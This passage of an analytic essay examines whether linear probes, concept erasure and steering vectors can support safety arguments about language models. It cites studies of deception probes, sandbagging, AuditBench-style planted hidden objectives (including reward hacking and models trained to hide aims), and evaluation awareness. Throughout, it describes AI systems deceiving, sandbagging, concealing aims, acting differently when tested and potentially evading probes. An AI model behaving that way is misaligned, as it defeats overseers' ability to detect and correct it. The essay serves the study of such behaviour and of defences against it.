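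They also give an example in which there is a good reason. In 2025, models generally needed to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated deception, and the reasoning usually revealed the plan. So one could expect a monitor that reads this reasoning to catch complicated plans of a new kind. This justification depends on a limit on what the models can do, not on how they encode deception, so it will no longer hold once models can form such plans without writing them down.

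The linear representation hypothesis gives each feature one fixed direction, so a probe should detect deception in texts of any kind if deception is a single feature and the probe has found its direction. The hypothesis doesn't establish either condition. A network could follow the additive formula exactly while using ten directions for ten kinds of deception and none for deception in general. Even if a general direction exists, a probe trained on instructed lies may instead find the direction for being told to lie.

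The sandbagging result illustrates the second problem. When the researchers restricted the probe to a better-chosen set of directions, its AUROC rose from 0.606 to as much as 0.832. The whole method was still linear, so the activations contained a much better linear signal than the original probe had used. The researchers treat 0.832 as an upper bound. When they chose directions by what each one seemed to represent, the AUROC reached only 0.662.

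A successful test of the hypothesis doesn't show that a detector will work on kinds of deception it hasn't been tested on. A formation claim covers only the stated distribution of inputs, so confirming it for role-play provides no evidence about sandbagging. The universal claim would cover both, but only for features that the network has. Extrapolation also doesn't require the hypothesis, because a suitable non-linear detector might work on every kind of deception if they all went through the same non-linear mechanism.

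Evidence about the mechanism would help more. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether a model represents sentiment separately from topic requires examples in which one changes and the other doesn't. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to show that a probe tracks lying needs examples in which the model lies without being told to, and examples in which it is told to lie but doesn't. She could also edit the activation that the probe reads and check whether this changes the model's behaviour in several kinds of deception. If it does, she has some reason to expect the probe to work on another kind, but the result still wouldn't give her an error rate.

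### Can repeated testing replace that justification?

A developer can avoid some extrapolation by testing again whenever something changes. A new model version requires new tests anyway, because its activations are different. The developer usually has to fit a new probe, and the old probe's error rates don't apply to it. For example, Anthropic's researchers measured their probe's performance against attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and needed its own tests. The earlier results still give some confidence in the method of building and testing probes.

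Text-based monitors need new tests too, because models differ in how they write. Goyal and colleagues' detectors scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when using only the text of the replies.

Retesting also works for longer conversations if the tests are long enough. Lampinen and colleagues found that a factuality probe checked on isolated questions can give reversed readings after a long conversation, so the tests need to include realistic conversations as well as long documents. Using long inputs can be expensive. A probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the attacks in such prompts, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

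Each new test also adds a chance of approving a probe that should fail. Suppose a developer releases 20 versions, each with a probe that misses just over 1% of bad transcripts, and approves a probe only if it catches all 300 test examples. Each probe has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. To keep that chance near 5%, the developer would need about 600 examples for each version.

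A safety argument covers only a particular use, so a developer can narrow that use to match what it has tested. For example, it can limit conversations to tested lengths and release a new version of the model only after testing that version's probe. With those restrictions, a track record can support using a probe against known kinds of misuse, whether or not the linear representation hypothesis is true.

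Repeated testing can't show how well a probe detects behaviour for which nobody has realistic examples. Running the same role-play test on ten successive models only measures how well the probe detects role-play. A model might also come to evade the probe, which would make past error rates a poor guide to future ones. For a rare and serious behaviour such as strategic deception, the developer must either justify applying results from the available examples to the real behaviour, or make a safety argument that would hold even if the probe missed every case.

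## Which safety arguments need the claim to be true?

Safety arguments that can't rely on measured error rates need other evidence, such as what developers learn about a model's activations using linear tools. An absence argument is that a model has no hidden aim because a search of its activations found none. A removal argument is that a model can no longer use a concept because the developer erased it. A steering argument is that a model would behave well in real use because it behaved well in tests while a steering vector suppressed its awareness of being tested. All three can fail if the model encodes the relevant feature non-linearly, but each needs a different version of the hypothesis.

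### Searching for a hidden aim

A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues but doesn't admit to, such as promoting one country's interests. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one. Its tool finds a linearly encoded aim 90% of the time, never finds any other kind of aim, and never raises a false alarm. The developer runs the tool and finds nothing. The remaining risk is

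chance of an aim that the tool missed ÷ (chance of an aim that the tool missed + chance of no aim).

If any aim would certainly be encoded linearly, the tool misses 10% of aims. The chance that an aim exists and the tool misses it is then 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the risk after a search that finds nothing is 1 ÷ (1 + 90), or about 1.1%. If the chance of a linear encoding is 50%, the tool misses 55% of aims, and the risk is 5.5 ÷ (5.5 + 90), or about 5.8%. If the developer can rule out a linear encoding, the search is uninformative and the risk is still 10%.

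| Chance that an aim, if there is one, is linear | Risk after a 90% tool finds nothing | Risk after a perfect linear tool finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

If an aim is equally likely to be linear or non-linear, a perfect linear tool would lower the risk only from 5.8% to 5.3%, and running many imperfect ones can't lower it further. An aim that the first search misses is ten times as likely to be non-linear as linear, so a second linear search would probably miss it too. Becoming 90% confident that aims are linear would lower the risk to 2.1% with the same tool. False alarms matter much less. If the tool also flagged 20% of the models that have no aim, the 1.1% risk would rise to 1.4%.

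The absence argument needs only a formation claim, because a linear reader could detect the aim whether or not the model's later computation relies on that encoding. But to test a formation claim as Lee and colleagues define it, a researcher has to name the feature and supply correct labels, which she cannot do for an aim nobody has identified. She has to assume that any aim this model might have would be represented linearly at the layers she searched, which is the strong form of the hypothesis restricted to aims.

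Even if the aim is represented linearly, the tool still has to find it. A sparse autoencoder may fail, because its dictionary can miss most of the true directions even when every feature is linear, as happened in Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data.

A model might pursue an aim without encoding it, like the rule for knights in the earlier chess example. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Many animals behave roughly as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but a collection of separate habits produces this behavior. If a model pursued an aim this way, neither a linear nor a non-linear reader would find a pattern that stood for it. In the calculation above, such an aim counts among those the tool never finds.

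Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them would not tell them apart, but a magnet would. Likewise, a null result is evidence only against aims that the chosen tool could have detected.

### Audits of models with planted aims

Researchers can measure how often a search succeeds by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its trainers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective.

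The trial shows that people can find a concealed aim in a language model, but gives only a rough idea of how often. If the teams worked independently, three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. All four teams investigated the same model, so the trial doesn't show how success varies between aims. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

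*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by training models on either documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which also penalised earlier confessions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

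With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only text. One of them, which had another model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but sometimes helped a lot. On one model that opposed AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. On models that cheated at programming tests, they exposed a latent for the format of programming problems, but the investigator didn't work out what it meant.

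An audit can therefore succeed without providing evidence for linearity, because the investigator may have found the aim without using the activations. Success also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the aim. The best text tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and received the stricter training against confessing, the tools averaged 22.2%. If we treat each failed run as a null result, one such result lowers a 10% prior probability of a hidden aim to 1.5% at the 86.6% success rate, but only to 8.0% at the 22.2% rate.

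Nobody knows which group an unplanted aim would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so aims that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. In a real audit, someone would have to check whether any of the ten guesses was right.

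A tool can also fail for reasons unrelated to linearity. One *AuditBench* tool adds an "honesty" vector to the model's activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improves on it by using a new dataset to find the honesty direction and applying that direction differently. On models trained on documents, the investigator succeeded in about 83–91% of runs with the new tool, 35–39% with the original and 42–44% with no steering. After a null result, a prior risk of 10% would fall to about 6.5% with the original tool and to 1–2% with the new one. Both tools rely on an honesty direction, so the original's poor results were not evidence that the planted aims were non-linear.

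### Erasing a concept

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to behave differently when nobody is watching, and therefore erases the model's linear encoding of the concept of being watched from its activations. To conclude that the model can no longer use the concept, the developer needs the use claim, that the model's later computation relied on that encoding. The developer also needs to rule out other sources of the same information. The model might encode the concept non-linearly at the same layer, have another copy elsewhere, or be able to reconstruct the concept from related features.

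The best-known method is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). Its guarantee depends on the fact that a linear reader computes a score of the form w · a + b from an activation a, so its average score for a group of texts equals its score for the group's average activation. If texts with and without the concept have the same average activation, every linear reader gives both groups the same average score.

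Belrose and colleagues prove that in this case, no linear reader can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. The proof covers every loss that is convex in the score, including the usual losses for training probes. They also prove the converse, that if no linear reader can do better, the averages must be equal.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance. It does so in three steps:

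1. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
2. It removes the directions along which the groups' averages differ.
3. It undoes the rescaling.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction when a concept has two values, such as watched or unwatched.

Belrose and colleagues used the method to test whether language models rely on linear encodings of parts of speech. They erased these encodings at the input to every layer and measured how many bits the model needed per byte of text (fewer bits mean better predictions). As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

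| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random control makes this good evidence for the use claim. Removing a few random directions did almost no damage, but removing those carrying parts of speech made Pythia predict worse than a model that uses only token frequencies. LLaMA still predicted much better than that baseline. It may have relied on other kinds of information or obtained parts of speech in another way, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

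A less precise erasure method would have exaggerated the effect. An older method that also removes all linear information about the concept raised LLaMA's figure to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the larger increase to damage to other features.

The removal argument depends on the linear representation hypothesis when it goes from claiming that no linear reader can detect a concept to claiming that the model can't use it. Belrose and colleagues state that if no reader of some type can detect a concept, the model can't use it either, provided that readers of that type are powerful enough relative to the model. Linear readers don't obviously meet this condition, because a model's later layers are non-linear. The researchers cite evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces as a reason to think that non-linear erasure might be unnecessary.

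### Readers that the guarantee does not cover

The Othello model's stones show how a network can use a concept that is absent by LEACE's criterion. Suppose again that the activation consists of a stone's owner (1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") and whose turn it is (1 for Black, −1 for White). Black stones then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white stones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the four cases are equally common, each colour averages (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged. The next layer can still compute the colour, as shown earlier.

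*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups of two points after LEACE. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) states that a non-linear probe can also readily recover an attribute after linear erasure in real language models.

A linear probe can't reveal this problem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that, on the data used to fit LEACE, the best linear probe gives every text the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. That result confirms only that the software works, so a developer can't use it as evidence of removal.

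Even a linear classifier may recover an erased concept once it has other information. Belrose and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's representations of short biographies, before and after erasing gender from those representations. The classifier's success rates for women and men in the same profession typically differed by about 20 percentage points before the erasure and about 8 points after it, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the altered representations, the gap grew again to about 16 points.

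One possible explanation is that averages can be equal overall but differ within each profession. Suppose one number in the representation is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If all four groups are the same size, women and men have the same average, so LEACE again changes nothing. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can read their gender from the number. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tested this by fitting separate linear probes within each class of a task, and found that little leakage overall did not generally mean little leakage within the classes.

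Several newer methods also try to prevent non-linear classifiers from recovering a concept. Simai and colleagues train one network to rewrite each activation so that it no longer depends on the concept, and another to reconstruct the original from the rewritten version and the concept's value. On BERT activations for biographies, this reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with about 61% for the best earlier method at the same level of erasure. On LLaMA 3.2 1B, they compared the methods at a gender accuracy of about 63%, so some information about gender apparently remained.

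They also prove that the rewritten activation contains no information about the concept and keeps all other information, if the reconstruction is perfect and the rewritten activation is statistically independent of the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of all the other information in the activation, but gender, for example, is rarely independent of profession. The researchers also acknowledge that training may not achieve perfect reconstruction or statistical independence.

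Other methods involve different compromises. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) found that keeping fewer dimensions of the representation made a concept steadily harder to recover. *MANCE* (2026) restricts edits to the region where a model's natural activations lie, which limits other changes. It also points out that the output of Obliviator, a leading non-linear eraser, can't go directly back into a model that expects an activation of the original size. Researchers can probe this output, but they can't run the model on it to see what the model can no longer do.

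No probe can show that a concept has been completely removed. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear probe, without damaging the rest of the activation, is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form. They also leave open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept non-linearly.

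A developer can still strengthen the removal argument by using probes at least as powerful as the model's later layers. If such a probe is well trained and can't recover the concept, the later layers probably can't either. Because a powerful probe may learn the task itself, it may recover the concept from information the model never uses. The developer would still have to withdraw the claim of removal, so the test errs on the side of caution.

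### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this, a developer can use a steering vector to suppress that recognition and repeat the test. If the model still behaves well, the developer would like to conclude that it would have behaved well even if it had not noticed the test.

That conclusion holds only if the vector changes the awareness that the model relies on when it decides how to act, which requires a local form of the use claim. If the vector doesn't change that awareness, the repeated test is no more informative than the first. The vector must also change little else, because one that happens to make the model more obedient could produce good behaviour that wouldn't occur in real use.

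The conclusion is about what the model would have done on the same prompt in a different internal state. Joshi and colleagues classify such claims as counterfactual and think they largely can't be verified without controlled supervision, because the researcher observes the effect of her edit, not the state she wanted to create.

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering Llama 3.3 70B away from awareness that it was being tested could expose sandbagging. Their linear probe for that awareness clearly outperformed random directions (AUROC 0.517) and prompt length (AUROC 0.584). They then gave the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It normally answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when they told it to underperform.

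They measured each intervention by how much of this 43-point loss it recovered. The table converts their results into accuracies.

| Intervention on the underperforming model | Loss recovered | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the probe's direction | under 5% | under 18% |
| Strengthening or weakening the best dictionary latent | 25% | about 26% |
| Strengthening a latent for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | about 25% |
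| Adding text to the prompt saying that the model is deployed | 83% | about 51% |

A developer who had tried to suppress the model's awareness of the test using only the probe's direction might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked hazardous knowledge, when it knew more than half of the answers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't use this representation of being tested to underperform. The experiment supports a formation claim for awareness of testing but not a use claim.

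The results for the dictionary latents are also less encouraging than they look. Each question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. If steering had only stopped the model from avoiding correct answers and left it guessing, it would have recovered 22% of the loss, almost exactly the figure for the emoticon latent. Nguyen and colleagues say that the latents may have changed the model's beliefs or only added targeted noise. But latents related to deception, testing or multiple-choice questions tended to have the largest effects, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

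Developers worry about models that behave differently when they notice a test. The model in this experiment underperformed because it was instructed to, so the experiment is not a fair test of steering for that case. A better trial would use a model known to change its behaviour when it notices a test. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 model that Hua and colleagues built to exhibit evaluation awareness. If the vector exposes the hidden behaviour in such a model, a negative result in another model is more informative.

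Side effects are also common. When Simai and colleagues added a vector to Qwen 2.5 7B to make its text less toxic, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.076, and to 0.029 at twice the strength. But the text also became less natural and drifted further from the topic of the prompt. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly the original model predicts it, rose from 3.44 to 4.03, and to 6.60 at twice the strength. Their non-linear method had similar side effects at high strengths, so the problem isn't specific to linear steering.

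In *AuditBench*, the original honesty vector often made models admit to misconduct that they had not been trained to commit. This misled the investigator and lowered its success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. A vector meant to reduce a model's awareness of being tested could cause the opposite error by making the model seem better behaved than it is.

A developer that uses such a result in a system card, its published report on a model's tests, should therefore include evidence that the vector works. Readers need to know whether the vector exposed hidden behaviour in a model built to have it, whether random vectors of the same length had the same effect, and how much the vector harmed performance on ordinary tasks. Without this evidence, readers who learn that the model still behaved well can't rule out that the vector left the model's awareness intact.

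### What controls can replace

A developer with good controls doesn't need to know whether features are linear in general. The calculation for a hidden aim uses a 50% chance of linearity and a tool that finds 90% of linear aims, but the result depends only on their product, a 45% chance of finding an aim. If a trial with realistic planted aims showed directly that the tool finds 45% of them, the risk after a null result would be 5.8% however the aims were encoded. The developer could then leave the hypothesis out of the argument, but would have to defend the claim that the planted aims were realistic.

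Combining different kinds of methods also reduces the dependence on linearity. Suppose the developer adds a behavioural search, which examines only what the model does and finds half of all aims however the model encodes them. If the two methods miss aims independently, and the odds that an aim is linear are even, the risk falls from 5.8% to 3.0%. Adding a second linear tool that finds 90% of linear aims would instead lower it only to 5.3%. Even if the developer assumes that no aims are linear, the behavioural search reduces the risk from 10% to 5.3%.

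*AuditBench* shows that different methods find different things. None of the tools that used activations helped the investigator identify the models that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. A tool that had models write the user's side of a conversation helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who worked at Anthropic. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor, raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 in 64 runs on models that deferred to users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 on models that withheld information to protect animals.

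Still, independence is a strong assumption. A model that is good at concealing an aim in conversation may also have been trained in a way that makes the aim hard to read from its activations. If the behavioural search finds only aims that the linear tool would also have found, the risk stays at 5.8%.

### From one feature to every feature

The table ranks the arguments by how much of the hypothesis they need, from least to most. The last row is a strategy Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022, in which researchers would list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous.

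| Conclusion | What must be true | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| A detector makes few errors on cases like those in its tests | Nothing about linearity | None |
| The model behaves well when unaware of a test | The vector changes the awareness that the model relies on, and little else | One feature in the tests used |
| The model lacks a particular aim | The aim, if present, would be linear where the developer searched | One feature in one model |
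| The model can no longer use a particular concept | The model used it only through the linear encodings that the developer erased | One feature, but every route to it |
| The model has no hidden aim | Any aim it could have would be linear where the developer searched | Every possible aim |
| The model has no dangerous feature | Every feature is linear, the list is complete, and people can interpret each entry | Every feature |

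The steering argument and the search for a particular aim need only local claims, which researchers can test with one feature in one model. The argument from removal is harder to support, because a developer who has tested one route can't be sure there isn't another. The arguments in the last two rows need near-universal claims. Testing features one at a time can't establish these, since the aim that matters may be one nobody has thought to test for.

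A developer can narrow its conclusion so that it relies on several local claims instead of a near-universal one. For example, it could plant a range of aims using several training methods, measure how often its tools find each aim, and then conclude only that its model probably lacks aims of those kinds. This conclusion is testable, but it offers little assurance about an aim that arose in some other way during ordinary training.
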